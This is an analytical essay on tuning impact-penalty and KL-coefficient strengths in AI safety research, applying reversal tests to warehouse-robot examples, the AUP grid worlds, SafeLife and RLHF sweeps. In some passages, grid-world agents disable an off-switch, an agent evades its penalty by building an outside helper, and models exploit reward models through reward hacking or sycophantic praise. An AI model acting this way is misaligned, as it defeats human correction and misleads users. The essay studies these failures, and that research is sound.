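The true value can also be written as 1.25 − 0.05(x − 5)². Missing the best number by one aisle loses 0.05, while missing it by five loses 1.25, or 25 times as much. Small mistakes near a smooth peak therefore lose little value. Any λ from 0.15 to 0.3 gives at least 1.11, which is 89 percent of the maximum.

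This reduces what the reversal test requires of a team. The test relies on exact peaks being rare, but a wide range of values can be nearly as good as the peak. A team at λ = 0.18 gets a true value of 1.23, so moving to 0.2 would gain it less than 0.02. The team can reply that no nearby value is better by enough to justify retraining, without having to show that 0.18 is the best value. A team at 0.1 can't say this, because moving to 0.2 would gain it 1.25.

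For the household robot and the vase, the peak is flat. The robot takes the careful route at every λ between 2/3 and 8, so a small change in either direction from λ = 2 makes no difference. A designer who said that both changes would be harmful would be wrong, even though the setting is good. The robot takes the same route at λ = 0.7, but at a slightly lower value it would break the vase.

The warehouse peak is also steeper on one side. Halving λ from 0.2 loses 1.25, but doubling it loses only 0.31. This is a version of Bostrom and Ord's argument from risk, and it gives a team that doesn't know where the peak is a reason to prefer a stronger penalty. Because the argument favors raising λ over leaving it unchanged, a team that relies on it should be fairly open to an increase. If the team objects to an increase as firmly as to a decrease, it still has to explain why.

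Testing in large steps can also make an ordinary penalty strength look like a peak. Suppose the team tries only strengths of 0.1, 1 and 10, whose true values are 0, 0.45 and about 0.05. The team can correctly report that both raising and lowering the strength from 1 made the results worse. Yet a strength of 1 gives the company barely a third of the value it would get at 0.2.

### The same number with a different reward

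So far a has stayed at 1. Suppose a software update records the robot's reward in cents instead of dollars, so that a becomes 100. If the team leaves λ at 0.2, the best x for the robot rises from 5 to 500, and it will probably rearrange every aisle in the building. To keep the robot's behaviour the same, the team has to raise λ to 20.

Keeping the same λ when the scale of the reward changes therefore alters the balance between reward and penalty. Here, the penalty becomes a hundred times weaker relative to the reward unless the engineer changes λ to 20. Bias towards the current coefficient can thus cause a large change in behaviour, which is not what we would expect from a preference for the status quo.

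A published experiment shows the same dependence. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli trained agents in small grid worlds with a penalty for changing their ability to pursue a set of other, randomly generated goals. In most of these worlds, reaching the main goal earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which left the agent unable to pursue any of the other goals. They scaled the penalty so that losing all of that ability counted as 1 before it was multiplied by λ, so reaching the goal brought a total of 1 − λ. When λ was above 1, the agents never finished the task that way.

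If the goal had been worth 10 on the same penalty scale, the total would have been 10 − λ, and λ = 2 would have left plenty of reason to finish.

It is better to apply the tests to the ratio λ/a, or to the resulting behaviour, than to λ alone. In the warehouse, λ = 0.2 with a = 1 is the same setting as λ = 20 with a = 100.

### A temporary fault in the warehouse

The double reversal test can also be applied to a penalty. Suppose designers think the penalty strength λ should neither rise nor fall. They imagine a temporary disturbance that would change how far the system departs from its baseline, and ask whether it would be good to adjust λ to prevent that change. If so, they ask whether it would be good to restore the old λ once the disturbance ends. If not, there is a prima facie case that the new λ would have been better even without the disturbance.

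In the warehouse, the disturbance is a faulty scanner that counts every parcel twice, which doubles a from 1 to 2. The supplier needs several months to repair it. Two teams run identical warehouses, except that one starts with λ = 0.1 and the other with λ = 0.2. Both respond by doubling λ, so that their robots go on changing the same number of aisles as before. (A cap on the number of aisles would have made this unnecessary.)

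| Situation | First team: λ | Aisles | True value | Second team: λ | Aisles | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fault | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Fault, λ unchanged | 0.1 | 20 | −10 | 0.2 | 10 | 0 |
| Fault, λ doubled | 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| After repair, new λ kept | 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 0.94 |
| After repair, old λ restored | 0.1 | 10 | 0 | 0.2 | 5 | 1.25 |

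Both teams were right to double λ during the fault. Once the supplier has repaired the scanner, the first team gets 1.25 if it keeps 0.2 and nothing if it goes back to 0.1. It should keep 0.2, so 0.1 was too weak even before the fault. The second team gets 0.94 if it keeps 0.4 and 1.25 if it goes back to 0.2. It should go back, so 0.2 passes the test.

The fault corresponds to the poison in Bostrom and Ord's water story, the higher λ to the therapy, and the number of aisles to intelligence, although here the lasting effect of the "therapy" is to reduce that number. Going back to the lower λ only means editing a number, so a refusal to do so is less likely than in their story to come from disgust at the method.

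The fault must also affect only the proxy objective. If parcels had really become twice as valuable, the true value would have been x − 0.05x², which is highest at ten aisles. The second team's robot would have moved from five aisles to ten without any change in λ, and doubling λ would have been a mistake.

A setting can pass this test without being the best. The second team has compared 0.2 only with 0.4. If a team starts at 0.15, doubling takes it to 0.3, and the true value is the same at both settings, so in this example doubling the reward exposes only penalties weaker than 0.15. It can never expose a penalty that is too strong, because a larger reward always leads the team to raise λ.

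To detect a penalty that is too strong, the team has to imagine the opposite fault, in which the scanner misses half the parcels. A team at λ = 0.4 would then lower it to 0.2 to keep its robot at 2.5 aisles. After the scanner is repaired, the team would get 1.25 by staying at 0.2 and 0.94 by returning to 0.4, so 0.4 was too strong. The best setting, 0.2, passes this version too. Every λ from 0.15 to 0.3 passes both versions, but if the imagined faults raise or lower the reward by only a tenth, the range narrows to about 0.19 to 0.21.

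Inertia can distort the answer, because the higher λ is already in the configuration file when the supplier repairs the scanner. A team that dislikes changing settings will leave it there, even if the old value was better. If a team starts at λ = 0.2 and never restores the setting, λ would be 1.6 after three such faults, and the robot would change less than one aisle.

Bostrom and Ord distinguish a parameter's current value from what happens to it if nobody intervenes. The distinction matters here because the number of aisles will change unless the team changes λ. The team can ask the question twice, first supposing that the higher λ stays until someone removes it, then supposing that it expires with the fault unless someone renews it. If the answer changes with the default, the team is probably judging the default rather than the penalty.

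### When training leaves lasting traces

The argument from the first team's choice works only if both routes lead to the same end state. If a and λ are the same, the formula x = a/λ gives five aisles whether the team moved directly from 0.1 to 0.2 or got there by way of the fault. But a trained system's behaviour also depends on what it has learned.

Suppose each round of training moves the robot halfway from its current number of aisles to the number that maximizes its reward. The first team notices the fault one round late, after the robot has gone from 10 aisles to 15. The team then raises λ to 0.2, and the next round brings the robot down to 12.5 before the repair. Two rounds after the repair, it is at 6.9 aisles. A robot whose λ had gone directly from 0.1 to 0.2 would be at 6.25 after two rounds. This gap halves with each further round, so it almost disappears if training goes on long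 enough, but it remains if the team stops early.

Something similar could happen with language models. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes two restraints on training: a KL penalty for departing from the starting model, and a limit on how far training may move the model from its current version. A disturbance doesn't change the starting model, but it can change the current version, from which the next step begins. After a change in β, a model with only a little further training might therefore still show effects of the disturbance. Experiments would have to show whether those effects are large enough to change the verdict, and the answer could differ between models.

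A change of baseline could have a larger lasting effect. Suppose that during the fault somebody updates the robot's record of the normal layout, so that ten rearranged aisles now count as zero departure. After the repair, λ = 0.2 allows the robot to change five more. That makes fifteen in all, with a true value of −3.75, while the direct route changes only five, with a true value of 1.25. The coefficient and the reward are the same in both cases, but the first team would be wrong to treat the end states as the same.

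Other traces are outside the system. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robotic factory assistant that breaks expensive equipment because its designers specified the reward badly. The designers can correct the reward immediately, but the equipment remains broken. If the warehouse robot had damaged the shelving during the fault, further rearranging might have become more dangerous. Keeping the higher λ could then be right in the damaged building, but this would not show that 0.1 had been too weak in the intact one.

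Engineers can check some of this by experiment, which Bostrom and Ord could not do. If the first team saved a copy of its robot's software before the fault, it can train the copy directly with a = 1 and λ = 0.2 and compare it with the robot that went through the fault. If the two behave differently, the team can disregard the fault scenario and judge the copy, which shows what the stronger penalty does without a disturbance. The team still has to decide whether that behaviour is better.

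### Judging whether to go back

In the warehouse, the right decision is easy to find because the example gives the formula for true value. Real designers don't have such a formula, or they would use it as the reward. They can't rely on the proxy objective instead. With a = 1, the proxy gives 10 for ten aisles and 5 for five, so designers who judged by it would always prefer the weaker penalty.

The team also cannot use the reward minus the penalty, because each coefficient's result is the one that maximizes the formula with that coefficient. With λ = 0.1, the formula gives 5 for ten aisles and 3.75 for five, which favours going back to 0.1. With λ = 0.2, it gives 0 for ten aisles and 2.5 for five, which favours staying at 0.2.

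Someone therefore has to judge the behaviour itself, and that judgement can bring back bias towards the familiar world. Suppose the second team's manager dislikes the new layouts and values faster packing at 0.3 per aisle instead of 0.5. Five aisles are then worth 0.25, and two and a half are worth 0.44. After the repair, the manager will want to keep λ at 0.4 and will conclude that 0.2 was too weak. The team will have rejected the best setting, 0.2, even though it followed every step of the double reversal test.

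The double reversal test can expose an attachment to the old coefficient, because in its story the team works with a different one for a while. It helps much less with an undue attachment to the familiar world, because that attachment affects the answer at every step. The reversed carbon dioxide example checks for this more directly. The warehouse manager could imagine that the staff had always worked with the five rearranged aisles, and ask whether giving them the original layout would be worth slowing down the packing.

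Even an unbiased judge may lack the information to decide. Naiff and Goel warn that a system may predict long-term effects of its actions that its designers don't foresee, so the designers could believe they were still in the safe range after leaving it. For example, rearranging ten aisles might look like a harmless improvement for years even if it blocked a fire exit.

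## Impact penalties: what happens as the coefficient rises and falls

The warehouse example had a formula for true value, so anyone could calculate its best λ. Researchers who train agents have to try several strengths and see what the agents do. An early example is the work on attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner and colleagues first posted in 2019. AUP is the method behind the grid-world agents that never reached their goal when λ was above 1. Their worlds had only a few dozen states each, but the results show what goes wrong when λ is too low or too high, and why one value may not suit every environment.

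### How attainable utility preservation works

Spilled paint hinders every goal that requires a clean factory floor. Turner and colleagues reasoned that an agent that stays able to pursue many different goals will usually stay able to pursue the correct one, even if nobody has written it down. The designer therefore gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals and penalizes each action according to how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing.

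For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. Later rewards count for slightly less than earlier ones. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the formulas are:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and an agent that does nothing could still earn 4 for one and 6 for the other. Pushing a crate into a corner would cut the 4 to 1 and leave the 6 alone. The penalty is 3 and the scale is 10, so at λ = 0.67 the push lowers the agent's reward by 0.67 × 0.3, or about 0.2. A push that raised the 4 to 7 would lower the reward by the same amount, because AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses.

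Dividing by SCALE cancels the units of the auxiliary rewards, but not those of the main reward. Turner and colleagues prove that λ must still change in proportion to the main reward, as it did in the warehouse.

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and others had proposed in 2018. Naiff and Goel give its distance measure, which in slightly changed notation is:

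d(s, b) = (1/N) · Σ max( reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0 )

The sum covers all N states y of the world. The quantity reach(s, y) is 1 if the agent is already in state y and falls towards 0 as the number of steps needed to reach y grows. The formula compares the actual state s with the baseline state b and counts only losses in reachability.

### Five small worlds

In each world the agent could move one cell at a time or stand still, for at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for its task, which in four of the worlds was to reach a goal cell. Turner and colleagues also deducted 2 from its score if it caused a particular side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction. Finishing the task therefore scored 1 without the side effect and −1 with it, and doing nothing scored 0.

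The table shows which agents achieved the best possible outcome. One version of AUP planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world, while the model-free version learned by trial and error.

| World | Side effect | No penalty | AUP with planning | Model-free AUP | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
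| Damage | Bumping into a person | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correction | Disabling an off-switch | No | Yes | No | No |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the conveyor belt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The default λ was 0.67 for AUP and 0.2 for relative reachability. Turner and colleagues kept 0.2 to match Krakovna's earlier results. They give no argument for choosing 0.67, though they also tested other values. The two coefficients multiply different distances, so their ratio doesn't show that AUP's penalty was about three times as strong.

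Turner and colleagues attribute the failures of relative reachability to its baseline and to its counting only losses. They expect that it would have passed in all five worlds if it had used AUP's baseline and, like AUP, counted gains as well as losses. In Offset, the agent with no penalty did well, while the penalty gave the relative reachability agent an incentive to put the vase back. A higher λ would presumably have strengthened that incentive, at least until the agent stopped rescuing the vase.

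### Too high and too low

When the agent reaches the goal cell, every Qᵢ(s, a) falls to zero, so PENALTY equals SCALE and the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. This is 0.33 at λ = 0.67 but −0.5 at λ = 1.5, so at the higher value the agent does better by staying away from the goal.

This ceiling exists because the task reward can never exceed 1. Armstrong and Levinstein recommend capping the task reward for a related reason. Without a cap, a system might find a plan whose reward outweighed a very large penalty.

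Small values of λ, by contrast, let the agent push the crate into the corner in Options. Useful values for the model-free agent in that world therefore lie below 1 but not too close to 0.

In Correction, by contrast, the episode ends within two steps unless the agent disables the off-switch, so the agent can't reach the goal without disabling it. The best it can do is let the episode end and score 0. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that strength it would never finish the task in Options or Damage.

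The model-free agent compares each action with doing nothing for a single step. Turner and colleagues illustrate the problem with one auxiliary goal, staying switched on. With their default settings, an agent that disables the switch now can expect a total of 250 for this goal. An agent that waits one step can still disable the switch on the next, so it can expect 249. The penalty is based on this difference of 1, although the real choice is between staying on and being off. Raising λ above 1 doesn't correct the comparison. It probably keeps the agent away from the switch only by making its main goal no longer worth reaching.

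The planning agent looks far enough ahead to compare staying on with being off, and it left the switch alone at λ = 0.67. A team adjusting λ with only the model-free agent would have had to choose between an agent that disables its off-switch and one that doesn't work.

The choice of λ would also depend on how the team scored the results. With λ at 0.67, the model-free agent gets 1 in four of the five worlds and −1 in Correction, for a total of 3. With λ above 1, its total could be at most 1, from Offset, the only world without a goal cell, so the lower value scores better. But if the team deducted 10 for disabling an off-switch, the total at 0.67 would be −5, and an agent that did nothing in any world would score higher.

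### Starting high and coming down

Turner and colleagues suggest that a designer can "seemingly" lower λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the grid-world results and drops the "seemingly". The method is attractive because an agent whose penalty is too heavy just stands still, so the first failures should be harmless.

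Lindner and colleagues object that lowering the coefficient λ in fixed steps can skip the safe range, the danger Armstrong and Levinstein raised for very powerful systems. Lindner and colleagues say other common ways of tuning λ have the same problem.

A change to the household robot example shows how this could happen. The fast route past the vase still earns 10 at a distance of 4, but the careful route now takes so long that it earns only 2.6, at a distance of 1. The team starts at λ = 10 and lowers it by 1 each time.

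| λ | Fast route | Careful route | Stay in dock | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | −0.4 | 0 | Stay in dock |
| 2.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | Careful route |
| 2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | Fast route |

As the team lowers the penalty coefficient from 10 to 3, the robot does nothing. At 2, it breaks the vase. The careful route is best only when the coefficient is between about 2.47 and 2.6, and the team skipped that range by going from 3 to 2.

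If the careful route earned 2.4, no penalty coefficient would make the robot choose it. The fast route earns 2.5 per unit of distance, so any penalty light enough to make the careful route worthwhile would make the fast route better still. Armstrong and Levinstein's warning that a safe range of coefficients might not exist can therefore apply to a robot with three options as well as to very powerful systems.

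The jump matters less when the team works in a simulator. After seeing the robot stay in its dock at 3 and break a simulated vase at 2, the team can try 2.5 and find the careful route. This works only if somebody notices the broken vase and the simulator resembles the real room. If the system is powerful enough to do serious damage during the test, the team might not get another try after setting the coefficient too low. Armstrong and Levinstein add that designers who know little about the right value also know little about how fast to approach it.

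Lindner and colleagues give a further reason to expect a narrow range in some environments. Where small causes have large effects, as in the weather, almost anything an agent does leads to a world very different from the one in which it did nothing. A penalty on all such differences will stop the agent from acting unless λ is small, and a small λ may also let it cause real harm. The problem is worse for an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions better, because it foresees more of the differences.

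Armstrong and Levinstein prefer to exempt the wanted effect from the penalty instead of weakening the penalty on everything. In one of their examples, a laser could deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI system calculates the laser's horizontal coordinate and another calculates the vertical one. Each measures its impact as if the other were switched off. The laser would then miss even with one correct coordinate, so providing that coordinate counts as a small change. When both systems provide the correct coordinates, the laser deflects the asteroid. The approach requires people to specify the wanted effect in advance, and Armstrong and Levinstein say it fails if the systems can find out that they are both switched on.

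### The reversal tests and a value found from above

A team that has lowered λ from a high value can answer half of the reversal test. It knows why it shouldn't raise λ again, because it has watched the agent do nothing at higher values. But it stopped at the first value where the agent was useful, so it has no results from lower ones.

Suppose the warehouse team starts with a high λ and lowers it until the robot changes two aisles, which the team counts as useful. This happens at λ = 0.5, where the true value is 0.8. The best setting, 0.2, would give 1.25. Another team might start at 0.05, where the robot does more harm than good, and raise λ until the benefit exceeds the harm. It would stop just above 0.1, with a true value close to zero. Both procedures are sensible, but the teams reach different settings because they started at different values and agreed on different stopping points.

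The double reversal test can show that the first team was too cautious. Suppose the scanner misses half the parcels for a few months, so that a falls from 1 to 0.5, and the team lowers λ to 0.25 to keep the robot at two aisles. After the repair, with λ still at 0.25, the robot changes four aisles, for a true value of 1.2. Returning λ to 0.5 would reduce the true value to 0.8, so the team should keep 0.25, which means 0.5 was too strong. The test would not have revealed this if the scanner had counted every parcel twice instead. The team would have raised λ to 1 and, after the repair, rightly returned it to 0.5.

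The team may still have a good reason to stay at 0.5. If it doesn't know where the harm begins, lowering the coefficient risks a large loss for a gain of at most 0.45. This is Bostrom and Ord's argument from risk, and it requires at least a rough estimate of how likely the loss is and how bad it would be, which the search from above doesn't provide.

### When no strength is right

Suppose that in Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant, where the penalty counts only the mass of the waste, one reaction earns 10 and releases 2 kilograms of poison, while another earns 9 and releases 5 kilograms of oxygen. The system compares 10 − 2λ, 9 − 5λ and 0 for leaving the plant idle. It releases the poison when λ is below 5 and leaves the plant idle when λ is above 5. It never chooses the oxygen reaction, because that reaction earns less and incurs a larger penalty.

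No comparison of penalty strengths would help here. A team at λ = 1 could try 0.9 and 1.1, correctly report that neither was better, and so pass the reversal test while the plant was releasing poison.

A heavier penalty can do harm. If the oxygen reaction earned 11 instead of 9, the system would choose it at any λ below 1/3. Raising λ from 0.2 to 1 would then make the plant switch from oxygen to poison, because the poison weighs less.

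If the distance measure counts only the poison, then with the original rewards the system compares 10 − 2λ with 9 and chooses the oxygen at every λ above 0.5. The team no longer has to find a narrow range for λ. But somebody has to tell the system which waste is poisonous, and penalties on change were supposed to spare designers from listing such things. Lindner and colleagues note that AUP can take such values into account through its auxiliary goals, but designers could specify those goals badly too.

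AUP has a limit that changing λ can't remove. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out that the options AUP protects are the agent's. An action that ruins someone else's prospects without affecting the agent's may therefore incur no penalty. Naiff and Goel describe a related loophole. An agent penalized for gaining abilities can build a second system outside its control and let that system gain them instead. The second system's later actions don't count towards the agent's penalty, so raising λ may make little difference.

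### Larger environments and later work

SafeLife, built by Wainwright and Eckersley, is a game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The game has billions of possible states, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) says that AUP and relative reachability needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments like it. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli adapted AUP to SafeLife. They rewarded their agent for creating grey cells or removing red ones, and measured side effects by how much it disturbed green cells, which did not affect its reward.

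"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration, and left out the division by SCALE, so its default λ of 0.1 is not comparable with the earlier 0.67. It also raised λ during training, from almost zero to 0.1, instead of lowering it. The final value was fixed in advance, so the increase was a way to train the agent, not a search for the right strength. The paper acknowledges that an agent could still make serious mistakes while learning.

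The researchers tuned their settings on only one of four tasks and then used them on all four. On the tuning task, the agent caused 28 percent of the side effects of an agent trained by the same algorithm without a penalty. On the others it caused 39, 63 and about 75 percent. It earned more reward than the unpenalized agent on two tasks, about the same on one, and less on the task where it caused 63 percent of the side effects. The tuning gave no evidence that a λ of 0.1 was right for the other three tasks, though these differences don't prove that another value would have been better. The percentages are also imprecise. In a separate experiment on the tuning task, with the same default settings but newly generated levels, the figure was just over half instead of 28 percent.

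That experiment tested λ values of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely at higher values. The default was 0.1, the lowest of the four, so the experiment shows what happens when λ rises but not when it falls a little. It tested no values between 0.1 and no penalty at all. A team would also have to try a value like 0.05 to meet the reversal test in full.

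More recent designs have changed other parts of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's comparison with doing nothing at each step but penalizes only changes for the worse. In the Correction world, an agent using the version of AUP that counted only losses disabled the off-switch. A designer who adopts the newer penalty would need to test separately for this behavior, because no λ can penalize a change that the measure counts as zero.

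Overman and Bayati (2026) argue in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that a fixed λ can also become too weak or too strong when the environment changes. A value chosen from a sweep under one set of conditions may then be wrong under the next, even if the reward, baseline and distance measure stay the same.

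## The KL coefficient in language-model training: what comparisons of settings have found

The SafeLife experiment did not test penalties slightly weaker than the default. Researchers training language models have tried weaker penalties, including none at all. The best penalty strength, β, has varied considerably between experiments, partly because some rewards were more reliable than others.

### The objective and its exact solution

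For each prompt x, a language model gives every possible answer y a probability π(y|x). Engineers train it to maximize the expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from the reference policy:

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · D(π‖π_ref)

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that for any one prompt the best policy is:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. At the best policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another cannot help, so r − β · ln(π/π_ref) must have the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives the formula, which multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. An answer that the reference policy would never give therefore has zero probability under the new policy, whatever its reward.

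With two candidate answers, the formula multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in reward. In one invented example, a user asks for an opinion on a bad poem. The reference policy criticizes it honestly 99 percent of the time and praises it 1 percent of the time, but the reward model gives praise a score of 1 and honest criticism 0.6. In a second invented example, a user asks for a difficult sum. The reference policy gets it right 20 percent of the time, and the reward model scores the right answer 0.4 higher than the wrong one.

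| β | Poem: chance of false praise | Sum: chance of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5% | 27% |
| 0.2 | 7% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 36% | 93% |
| 0.05 | 97% | 99.9% |

Lowering the KL coefficient β from 0.1 to 0.05 improves results on the sum by 7 percentage points, but it also increases false praise of the poem from about a third of the answers to nearly all of them.

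Zhao notes that practical training doesn't compute this solution, because nobody can list every possible answer. The algorithm samples some answers, scores them and adjusts the model a little at a time. The effect of β therefore also depends on how long the engineers train the model.

### Rising rewards and falling quality

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when training goes on for too long. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a "gold standard" reward model instead of people to label the training data for other reward models, called proxies. They then trained language models against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores. Too much optimization against a proxy lowered the gold score, an effect they called overoptimization.

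For reinforcement learning, they found that the gold score roughly follows this curve:

R(d) = d · (a − b · ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the score peaks at a divergence of 7.4 and returns to its starting value at a divergence of 54.6. The peak is fairly flat, so the score is still more than 90 percent of its maximum at half or double the best divergence.

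Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty. At a given divergence, it raised the proxy score a model could reach, but they found no measurable improvement in the gold score. In their setup, engineers could apparently have done as well by training without a penalty and stopping sooner. If that held everywhere, a team defending its choice of β would in effect be defending its choice of when to stop training.

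Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization still occurs when a model is trained directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. The same form of curve used in earlier work described how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers, with half the error of a quadratic curve. They also found that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer. A stronger penalty may therefore reduce how much a model changes overall while making the remaining change depend more on such features.

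Other results favor the penalty. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes to follow instructions and stopped each run early according to its win rate during training. Without a penalty, the smallest, middle and largest models beat a set of reference answers 12.8, 21.7 and 44.2 percent of the time. With a tuned KL penalty, the figures were 16.9, 27.6 and 52.8 percent. Early stopping did not replace the penalty in these runs, but Ackermann and colleagues did not compare the models at equal divergence, so the result doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding.

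### A sweep in which the weakest penalty did best

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared five values of β in training a model for creative writing. At each step, the model wrote two stories for the same prompt and a language-model judge picked the better one. Training then made the preferred story more likely relative to the reference policy. A larger judge that took no part in this training rated the results. Raychev and colleagues had trained the larger judge on readers' votes for stories on Reddit, and it agreed with 79 percent of the votes they had held back for testing.

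The five values were 0.1, 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.002. The separate judge's peak rating rose from 357 at 0.1 to 1122 at 0.002, although 0.02 did slightly better than 0.01. These are Elo ratings, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so the judge should prefer a story from the 0.002 model to one from the 0.1 model about 82 times out of 83.

The sweep shows that 0.1 was too strong for this task, so a team that had used it would fail the reversal test. A team that had used 0.002 couldn't pass either, because that was the lowest value in the sweep and 0.001 might have been better still.

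The researchers' default was 0.02, and the nearest settings in the sweep, 0.1 and 0.01, both did worse. A team that had tested only those three values could have reported that every change from 0.02 was harmful, although 0.002 did better than all of them. The worse result at 0.01 may be due to chance, since the sweep doesn't average over repeated runs.

Raychev and colleagues report a KL divergence from the reference policy of 0.061 at the peak rating for β = 0.1 and 0.887 at the peak for β = 0.002, but they treat these figures with caution. The original analysis smoothed the measurements before saving them, and some of the saved values are negative, which a KL divergence can't be. The last rating in each run has no KL figure, so the peak rating for β = 0.1 is 357 among the ratings with a KL figure but about 378 in the complete run. Raychev and colleagues conclude that the data do not establish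 a safe amount of divergence.

The sweep may also have favoured weak penalties because it stopped at step 260. A sweep twice as long might have favoured a higher β. In another of their experiments, with β at 0.02, the separate judge's rating peaked at 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460, while the training judge's rating kept rising, from 1808 to 1972. The training judge in that run reasoned before giving its verdict, unlike the one in the sweep. Runs with judges that did not reason first also declined after their peak, but usually by less.

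A model can also receive a high rating despite changes that a penalty might have limited. In one run at the default setting, 94 percent of the stories from the best-rated version had the same opening line. How reliably a learned judge can rate such unfamiliar text is a separate problem.

For the middle-sized model in their instruction-following task, Ackermann and colleagues tried coefficients of 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.1 and 0.15, and chose 0.1. It did better than the values on either side, which is the evidence the reversal test requires. In the story experiment, 0.1 was the worst setting. The two projects used different algorithms and rewards, so neither result shows which value the other project should use.

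### Replacing the reference policy

Engineers can also keep β fixed and change the reference policy. In a method that Ackermann and colleagues took from earlier work by Liu and others, the current model replaces the reference policy every few hundred steps. The changes the model has already made then count as familiar, and the penalty restarts from zero.

In theory, this is the same as weakening the penalty. Each round multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(gap/β), so k rounds at strength β lead to the same policy as one round at β/k. In the poem example, the chance of false praise would be 7 percent after one round, 36 percent after two, 80 percent after three and 97 percent after four, even though β would remain set to 0.2 in the configuration file.

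Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts, using a separate reward model both to label the training data and to judge the results. Replacing the reference policy, rather than keeping it fixed and tuning β, raised the win rate by 8 to 16 percentage points for three of four models and made almost no difference for the fourth.

They then checked whether a weaker penalty would have the same effect. They trained one model at β = 0.3, replacing the reference policy every 200 steps, and another at β = 0.06 with no replacements. After 1,200 steps, when the theory predicts similar policies, the proxy rewards were similar, but the separate judge gave the model with replacements a much higher score. They also tried keeping the original reference policy and lowering β each round, dividing it by two in the second round, by three in the third and so on. This did better than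 a fixed β but not as well as replacement.

Their explanation is that long training within each round brings the model to a region where small changes to its parameters hardly affect the reward. They found that the reward model was also more accurate there. Replacing the reference policy then keeps the model near that region in the next round, whereas if β is gradually lowered, the penalty still measures departure from the original starting point.

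Two procedures that should in theory reach the same result, and that earned similar proxy rewards, produced summaries of different quality. This is a real example of the problem that the lasting effects of training pose for the double reversal test.

Replacement did not help everywhere. In the instruction-following task, it did slightly worse than a tuned KL penalty for the middle-sized model (27.1 against 27.6 percent) and clearly worse for the largest (49.2 against 52.8). When Ackermann and colleagues repeated the procedure twice more for the middle-sized model, replacement did worse once and better once. Another of their methods, which dropped the KL penalty and instead discouraged steep changes in reward, did best at all three sizes.

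Replacing the baseline also involves no check on whether the departures so far have been good or bad. In the warehouse, updating the record of the normal layout let the robot go on to do harm. Updating the baseline in the summary task led to summaries that the judge rated higher.

### A penalty that grows with the reward

Kang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *GuirlVG*, trained a model to find the button or menu in a screenshot that matches a written description. A program can check the answer by testing whether the chosen point lies inside the right box. They started with β at their default of 0.04 and then tried other settings.

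| Penalty | β | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.04 | 83.4% |
| None | 0 | 84.7% |
| Fixed | 0.0001 | 85.6% |
| Scaled with reward | 0.0001 | 87.4% |
| Scaled with reward | 0.000001 | 77.5% |

The default penalty did worse than no penalty, and a penalty 400 times weaker did better than both. Scaling β with the reward, so that an answer with the maximum reward gets the full penalty and an answer with half the maximum reward gets half the penalty, gained another 1.8 percentage points. Kang and colleagues reasoned that high-reward answers are the most likely to cause overoptimization, but that the ordinary penalty doesn't grow with the reward, especially when the original model already gave those answers high probability.

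The evidence for scaling is weaker than it appears from the table. The comparison included only three fixed values of β, with none between 0.0001 and 0.04. Scaling can only weaken the penalty, so a slightly lower fixed β might have produced some of the same gain.

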